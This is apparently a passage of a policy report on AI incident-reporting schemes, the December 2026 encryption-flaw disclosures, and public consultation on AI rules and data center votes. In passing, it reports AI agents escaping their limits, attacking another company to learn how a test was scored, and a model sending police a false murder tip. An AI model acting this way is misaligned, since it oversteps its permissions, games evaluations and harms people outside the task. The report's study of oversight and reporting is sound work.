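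Accascina accepts that industry should go first, because it moves faster than governments. But he warns that whoever runs SAFE will end up deciding what counts as an AI incident, and that it is hard to add outside participation later. He cites the internet's system of names and addresses, whose coordination the United States began handing to a private body in 1998. By his account, that arrangement gained international legitimacy only in 2016. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help write SAFE's definitions and spread its lessons, but not to have a veto or see confidential reports.

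That would make SAFE more legitimate, especially in countries with no large AI developer. NASA gave pilots a more trustworthy place to send their reports, but this change would not do the same for a nervous company. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws a related lesson from aviation, that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate institutions because otherwise operators may suppress reports and regulators may politicise them. SAFE would keep regulators at a distance, but companies that build and sell AI would still help to run it. Some of SAFE's authors sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in which safeguards it recommends.

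Under the draft, no single company or part of the industry would control the findings. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, shows that companies can judge one another harshly without a public agency in charge. But every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, and the NRC can shut a plant that ignores INPO's advice. SAFE would have neither universal membership nor a regulator with that power behind it.

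### What companies get for being candid

Pilots file reports partly because doing so earns them limited immunity. Justin Flores, who commented on Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same after the summer's break-ins. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not its pilot reports it, whereas outsiders usually learn what an AI agent did only if the company tells them. Accascina replied that this was a good point, but that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

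TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a company newsletter, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that SAFE would have companies preserve. SAFE's draft states that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". This is fair to victims, who never agreed to take part in a test, but it means members take on legal risk in return for lessons that SAFE may publish anyway.

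Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. The alliance is relying on an existing habit in computer security, where companies routinely warn one another about attackers. That habit may not carry over to cases where a company's own agent attacked, say, a hospital, because the company would be admitting fault rather than seeking help as a victim.

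Incentives other than immunity could encourage developers to join SAFE. Large customers could refuse to buy from developers that don't join, and insurers could charge those developers more, much as the nuclear industry's insurer rewards good grades from INPO. A government could also offer a limited safe harbor like the one pilots have, which would still let victims sue.

### Rivals and their existing exchange

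The largest developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The four founders (Google through its DeepMind laboratory), Amazon and Meta have been trying it out.

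The forum's members share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or acting autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), three of the members also use the forum to detect Chinese competitors who copy their models.

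Fierce rivals can therefore cooperate, at least against a common opponent, but sharing their own failures is harder. The forum warns that information sharing quickly loses value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors.

The events of 2026 were a fair test of the exchange, which does not seem to have helped much. OpenAI first saw agents escape their limits in late May, more than a year after the agreement, but Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. Either OpenAI had not shared the earlier warning through the forum, or Anthropic had not searched its records in response. The agreement's narrow scope may explain this, although it covers autonomous capabilities, which would seem to include an agent escaping its limits.

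Engineers at AI companies also generally have no union to negotiate the terms of reporting for them. Pilots had a union to insist that the FAA should not receive their reports, and railway unions usually help to negotiate reporting terms. SAFE could partly make up for this by letting employees report directly and requiring members not to punish them for it.

### Whether aviation's methods suit AI research

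Some sceptics expect most of aviation's methods to fail in AI, whoever runs the exchange. Airlines can write useful checklists because they understand flying well, and they can rehearse emergencies in simulators. AI researchers often do not know which precautions matter. If they adopt a burdensome routine that does not fit their work, they may start skipping parts of it, notice that nothing bad happens, and come to see this as normal, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. The routine would then reassure outsiders without protecting anyone. Ontario's hospitals may have had a mild version of this problem, since nearly all reported using the surgical checklist but deaths barely fell.

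This is a good argument against copying aviation's checklists but a weaker one against reporting, which is most useful when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. Many of the precautions SAFE might recommend are also ordinary computer security, such as blocking every unapproved network connection, having someone independent check that a test is isolated, and stopping an agent automatically when it is unclear what it may do. An independent check would probably have revealed that Anthropic's test computers were connected to the internet.

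Lessons about the agents' behaviour will be harder to pass on. No security setting explains why OpenAI's agents attacked another company to learn how a test was scored. Developers replace their models within months, while aircraft of one type stay in service for decades, so a finding about one model may be out of date before SAFE can publish it. But a developer can run the same model through the same test hundreds of times, which no airline can do with a crew. Outsiders would need access to the model to check the result, and METR did not have access to the model that did most of the damage.

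Aviation-style reporting therefore seems to work best for containment failures, where the causes are familiar and the fixes work for any AI model. An exchange limited to these failures would still be useful, because they contributed to most of the serious break-ins of 2026.

### What should stay secret

Accascina proposes that SAFE keep reports confidential and make their lessons public. Any exceptions should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time, and the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. He worries that companies will treat embarrassment as a danger to the public. SAFE's draft makes this possible by making the 30-day public report subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company facing a lawsuit, for example, could delay its report for years.

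A much harder case for the rule arose on 5 December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that secures internet traffic. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that they had promptly told the US government, which they consulted about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms. They will not publish their methods either, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

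No AI system had attacked anyone, so this was a discovery rather than an incident, but it raises the same question about openness. When NASA's analysts see a hazard, they alert whoever can remove it. Here, that means everyone who uses the affected cryptography, and a detailed warning to all of them would also inform attackers. A software company can usually fix a flaw before publishing it, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years.

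The companies still made the most important lesson public by urging everyone to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. Defenders can follow this advice without knowing the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

But secrecy causes problems even here. An organisation that cannot replace every system at once does not know which to replace first, and outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem is. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according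 to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it announced that a model had found theoretical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms. Those findings did not threaten systems in use, according to L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that one of the attacks, on a weakened version of the HAWK scheme, was very easy to verify because anyone with the code could run it for a few hours and see whether it recovered the secret keys. Only a small group of people can check the December findings in this way.

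Withholding the method easily passes Accascina's test, and withholding the algorithms' names probably does too, because a name would tell skilled attackers where to look. The companies also consulted the government, so they were not the sole judges. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may have its own reasons to prefer secrecy. The NSA also reportedly asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The companies appear to be continuing, and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

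If that is right, secrecy will work only for a limited time. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third may well do the same. This makes it more important to set a publication date, which the companies have not done. They could promise to release the details once the most important systems have moved to the new standards, or let independent cryptographers review the decision every six months.

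The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. These dates would be of little use to an attacker, but without them outsiders can't check how promptly the companies told the government.

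## Public input into AI: company consultations, citizens' assemblies and local votes

The SAFE draft would let the public read some of what AI companies report, but would give them no say in what the companies build. People outside the industry have influenced AI in other ways. Companies have asked them how chatbots should behave, and universities and governments have convened panels of randomly chosen citizens. American voters have had far more power than anyone the companies consulted, but only over data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided where and how companies could build them.

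### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles for how they should behave. The model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and training then makes it more likely to give answers of that kind. Anthropic drew up the original principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, tried letting the public write the principles.

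For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily by race. The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants generally had to cast 30 votes before proposing their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

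The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. That was reasonable in 2023, but in July 2026 a Claude model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. As models gain abilities, the public may need to comment on subjects that were once irrelevant.

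To choose among the statements, the researchers did not simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, whose members had voted alike. It then estimated how likely a random member of each group was to agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

Suppose 95% of group A supports a statement but only 40% of group B does. Group A was nearly twice as large as group B, so about three quarters of all participants support the statement. But its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, which is below the cut-off of 0.723, so it fails.

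*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to object that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring gives a large dissenting group something close to a veto, but it does not protect people who are too few or too scattered to form a group. If 5% of participants had seriously objected to one statement but otherwise voted like everyone else, the software would have spread them across both groups, and their objection would hardly have affected the score.

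The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, clear language and the needs of disabled people.

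Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a test of language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Correct answers on school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people comparing models | 6 (±9) | 8 (±9) |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people comparing models | 0 (±9) | 22 (±9) |

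The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant. On a separate test of stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories.

The model trained on participants' wishes also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the model with Anthropic's constitution, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial assistant, so following their wishes made the model less like them. It was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused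 to answer.

These differences suggest that the public's principles changed the model's behaviour, but Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely it followed them. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of such constitutions, noted that nobody had investigated how closely models follow specific principles. Participants in the earlier study also never said what a model should do when two principles conflict, so Huang and colleagues left that to the model.

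Anthropic had promised only an experiment, so it could ignore the result. But it did add one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, according to the documentation published with the models in March 2024.

### OpenAI's survey and the rulebooks of 2026

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on it with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose requests on which reasonable people might disagree and showed each participant between five and 20 of them. For each request, the participant ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Spec itself.

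An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI notes that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The 80% figure may therefore overstate participants' support for OpenAI's rules. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

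OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the participants' reasons and inferred, for example, that they would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The other method was fully automated and could handle far more people, but it missed this.

OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to make. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They worried, among other things, that more permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, a risk that participants had little reason to consider when ranking one answer at a time. This is a fair point, but OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. It did not show them its final proposals. It also said it was less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in the Spec, so the public had the most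 influence over the rules it was already most willing to change.

OpenAI lists "legitimacy concerns" among the limitations of the exercise, because outsiders may struggle to interpret a process with so many automated parts. But both companies published what their participants submitted, so outsiders can at least check how the researchers used it.

The public appears to have only a small part in the rulebooks of 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in exercises like the 2025 one and learning from public feedback, but it does not let the public decide anything. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that explains its reasoning at length instead of listing separate principles. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude to comment on it, but does not appear to have repeated the 2023 experiment.

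In both consultations, the companies asked people how a chatbot should answer, but not whether to test hacking agents with the usual safeguards off or how soon to tell the public about a break-in. Those decisions caused much more trouble in 2026 than the tone of a chatbot's answers. They can also affect people who have never used the company's products, if an agent copies their data.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving the public more power through a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. They would study AI for three months, then choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research groups and members of the public. A submission from the public would need 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore the council's choices, but the federal government would then refuse to buy its models. Frazier expects few companies to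 give up that business, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the approved constitutions.

That would be a real consequence, which neither company's consultation had. But the council would depend on others for much of what it knew, because experts from government and industry would write its training materials and a federal agency would screen the submissions. The council would also be choosing between documents, and it is still hard to tell how closely a model follows such a document.

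### Panels of randomly chosen citizens

A citizens' assembly brings together a few dozen or a few hundred people, chosen partly at random. They hear from experts, discuss the subject and make recommendations. The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss university, worked with the University of Geneva to hold one on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the assembly's members were recruited. The national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter with a link to a short questionnaire about AI and could volunteer for the four-day assembly. Of the 734 who answered, 24% (about 176) volunteered. Forty people took part and produced 20 proposals.

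Only about one in 40 of the people invited offered to come. The organisers could balance the final group by age or sex, but people who will give up four days to discuss AI probably find it more interesting, or more worrying, than other people do. The questionnaire helps because it allows the volunteers' opinions to be compared with those of people who answered it but stayed at home. A similar check on "GM Nation?" showed how far its participants differed from the wider public.

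A university cannot put such proposals into law. The EPFL AI Center presents the assembly as a way to inform public debate.

The European Commission, which can propose laws, convened a larger panel that finished in November 2026. About 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 EU countries met for three sessions over three months. AI was only one of their subjects, which also included social media, political transparency and inequality. They made 23 recommendations in four areas, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. On information and technology, they asked for reliable information, safer online spaces and better media education. They also wanted people to be able to recognise attempts at manipulation and to benefit from new technology while its risks are managed, according to a Romanian news report, Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni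 propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*.

In its first response, the Commission did not say which of the panel's 23 proposals it would act on. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, thanked the panel for "thoughtful and valuable contributions", and the Commission said the proposals would inform its work on protecting democracy. A clearer answer may follow, but the breadth of the task makes one less likely, because officials can easily welcome a call for better media education and then do very little. The Cambridge board of 1976, by contrast, had to say whether one kind of research could go ahead, and the city council had to vote on it.

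Other governments have reacted in a similar way. The proposals of a citizens' jury at the University of Tübingen included a permanent jury on the use of AI in transport. The state's science minister said the recommendations gave "important impetus" to research, according to Bürgerrat's *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research*. An earlier Belgian panel of 60 people produced nine key messages about AI in the EU, according to the Belgian presidency of the European Union's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. A simple improvement would be for the government to promise, before a panel meets, to give a written answer, with reasons, to each recommendation.

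Ireland may offer a stronger test. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee there recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a party press release. An earlier Irish assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a referendum in 2018. But that assembly considered a specific clause of the constitution, and one on how AI will change a whole country could easily produce recommendations as broad as the EU panel's.

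### The data center votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They favoured limits in 40. In *Data Centers on the Ballot*, an analysis for a lobbying firm, Montminy (2026) sorts these and nine other 2026 measures into four kinds.

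| Kind of measure | Number | What voters could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and moratoriums | 24 | Whether to prohibit data centers, often those that draw over 25 megawatts, or to stop issuing permits for up to a year |
| Advisory questions | 10 | Nothing binding, but the vote told officials what residents wanted |
| Specific projects | 9 | Whether to allow rezoning, public borrowing or an agreement with the developer for a named site |
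| Approval and zoning rules | 7 | Whether, for instance, large projects need a public vote or developers must provide financial guarantees |

In a September count, 31 of 38 ballot measures came from citizens' petitions, so residents usually wrote the questions they voted on. The companies that consulted the public about their models chose the questions themselves.

Some of the results will be hard for officials to reverse. Monterey Park, California, already banned data centers in June by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. A measure in Kansas bans the data centers that use the most water for ten years on the same terms, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Giving voters this power is close to citizen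 control on Arnstein's ladder.

A group opposed to data centers says the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approves large projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

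Developers can still contest the results of local votes in court. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data center there, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). The city had issued a zoning certificate in December 2025, and a resident's appeal against the plans had failed in June 2026. Nine days after the vote, Prologis sued, arguing that the ban cannot apply to a project that already has permits and on which it has spent more than $42 million.

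The company has a reasonable case, since few people would build anything if a later vote could cancel their permits. But the residents can reasonably complain that they got a decisive say only after the city had approved the project and the company had begun to build. Much the same happened in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where planners approved a data center in November under the old rules because the developer had applied before the city tightened them.

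Local votes on data centers may have less effect than the results suggest. Daily Maverick's *The data centres are not the problem* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that local moratoriums formally cover about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity but will probably delay only 1.5 gigawatts. In the 20 states with the most data centers, about three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction.

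### Why power over a building is not power over a model

A town that bans a data center controls the use of its own land, but not which models a company trains, how the company tests them, or who may use them. A developer that cannot build in Trenton can rent computers in another state, and people in Trenton can still use the resulting model or be harmed by it. People outside a data center also can't easily tell whether its computers are storing photographs or running agents that have escaped their limits. Most of the work in data centers is still ordinary cloud computing, though AI is the main reason for building new ones, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026).

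If enough towns refused new data centers, they could make computing scarcer and slow down AI as a whole. This would be a crude form of control, because it would affect a hospital's diagnostic software as much as a hacking test. It might also help the largest companies. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) suggests that existing data centers may be able to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition.

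Many voters were not trying to control AI models. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials' lack of openness. Voters know about these issues from experience, and a local ballot is a sensible way to settle them.

Others seem to have used the votes to express a wider unease about AI. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) suggests that opposing a data center may feel like the only tangible way to register concern about AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) likewise describes land-use disputes as a proxy for anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. If so, politicians can learn from the votes that people are unhappy but not what to change, because someone who fears losing a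 job to AI votes the same way as someone who dislikes the hum of cooling fans.

Shortly after the election, a coalition of data center companies published the industry's first response, a "Good Actor Pledge" that dealt with the data centers themselves. Its seven commitments included being open about projects, paying for their own power, using less water and creating local jobs. These commitments may be worthwhile, but they would not have prevented any of the break-ins of 2026.

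The votes could still give voters indirect power over AI models, through politicians who saw the results. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Aziz Huq, a law professor, argues in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) that states and localities can use their existing powers to move the country towards national regulation. An earlier Jacobin article, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), called blocking data centers a tempting shortcut and said the real challenge was democratic oversight of how AI develops.

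### Whether consultation only lends approval

Several researchers warned about consultation without power before either company tried it. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues criticised "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part mainly to make its product look legitimate. They also pointed out that participation can exploit people, many of whom already improve AI systems for little credit or pay.

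In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues accept that participation can help communities but warn that companies can co-opt it. One of their examples is a Māori project in New Zealand that recorded and labelled hundreds of hours of Māori-language speech. The community then had to keep companies from obtaining the recordings. Its members had an unusually strong position because, unlike the people who ranked answers for OpenAI, they owned something the companies wanted and could withhold it.

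The two company consultations fit this critique fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the subject, recruited the participants, interpreted what they said and decided what to do about it. Supporters of consultation sometimes add to the suspicion. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who works for IBM but writes in a personal capacity, argues that listening to the public would align AI with society's expectations, ease anxiety and increase adoption. The first benefits the public if companies act on what they hear, but the other two benefit companies whether or not they act.

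Consultation can change things even when participants have no power. Denver residents talked planners out of consumer lessons, the public constitution produced a model with measurably less bias, and OpenAI revised its rules. These changes were small, but they mean the exercises were more than public relations.

The other reply is that it is unclear who should hold the power instead. People all over the world use these models. If the 1,002 Americans in Anthropic's experiment had cast binding votes, they would have set rules for users in India and Brazil who had no vote. A town deciding on a building does not have this problem, because most of the people who will live with the noise can vote. For a model, a national law or a condition on government contracts, as Frazier proposes, is more defensible than a company handing its decisions to a survey panel.

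But neither reply excuses a company from explaining its decisions. OpenAI could keep the right to refuse and still tell participants which of their proposals it had rejected and why, then publish the participants' responses. This would take little effort, and it would show whether the company tends to reject proposals that would cost it money.

### Whether the public knows enough

The experiments lend some support to the objection that ordinary people know too little to advise on AI. In trial runs, Huang and colleagues had trouble with the quality of responses, and teaching participants about the subject did not solve the problem. They therefore excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family. This improved the data but left out people whom AI may affect without their knowledge, such as a job applicant whose application no human reads.

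The people who remained agreed on most statements, though this is less impressive than it sounds because hardly anyone would vote against an AI being respectful. The model trained on their principles did as well as Anthropic's on tests of language and mathematics, which is evidence against the fear that amateurs would write rules that make a model useless.

How much knowledge people need depends on the question. Anyone can say whether a chatbot should take sides in politics, and an engineer's opinion is worth no more than a nurse's. A survey would be a poor way to find out whether a test computer is properly cut off from the internet, because that is a technical question. Many questions involve both values and technical facts, such as how much risk to strangers a company may take to test a dangerous model. The Cambridge board could handle a question of this kind because it had months to ask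 scientists what their assurances were based on.

A ballot gives people less opportunity to learn. Townhall's *Don’t Kill the AI Goose That Lays a Golden Egg* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the yes-or-no data center measures left out benefits such as jobs and tax revenue. It proposes that residents negotiate compensation with the company and then vote on the agreement. This is a good idea where a company is willing to negotiate early, and some places have done something similar. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved an ordinance that holds developers to their promises about jobs and tax revenue and limits size and noise if the village gives them tax breaks. However, a town with a ban in place can still negotiate, and a company that needs residents' votes has more reason to make a good offer, which weakens the column's objection to the measures.

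Lack of time is a harder obstacle to public input than lack of knowledge. Voting takes minutes, and OpenAI's participants needed to review only a few answers, but the formats that let people learn most take days or months. Only one in 40 of the people the Swiss organisers invited offered even four days. Frazier's council would involve three months of study and a two-year term, which would rule out most people with jobs or young children unless the government paid them properly and protected their jobs.
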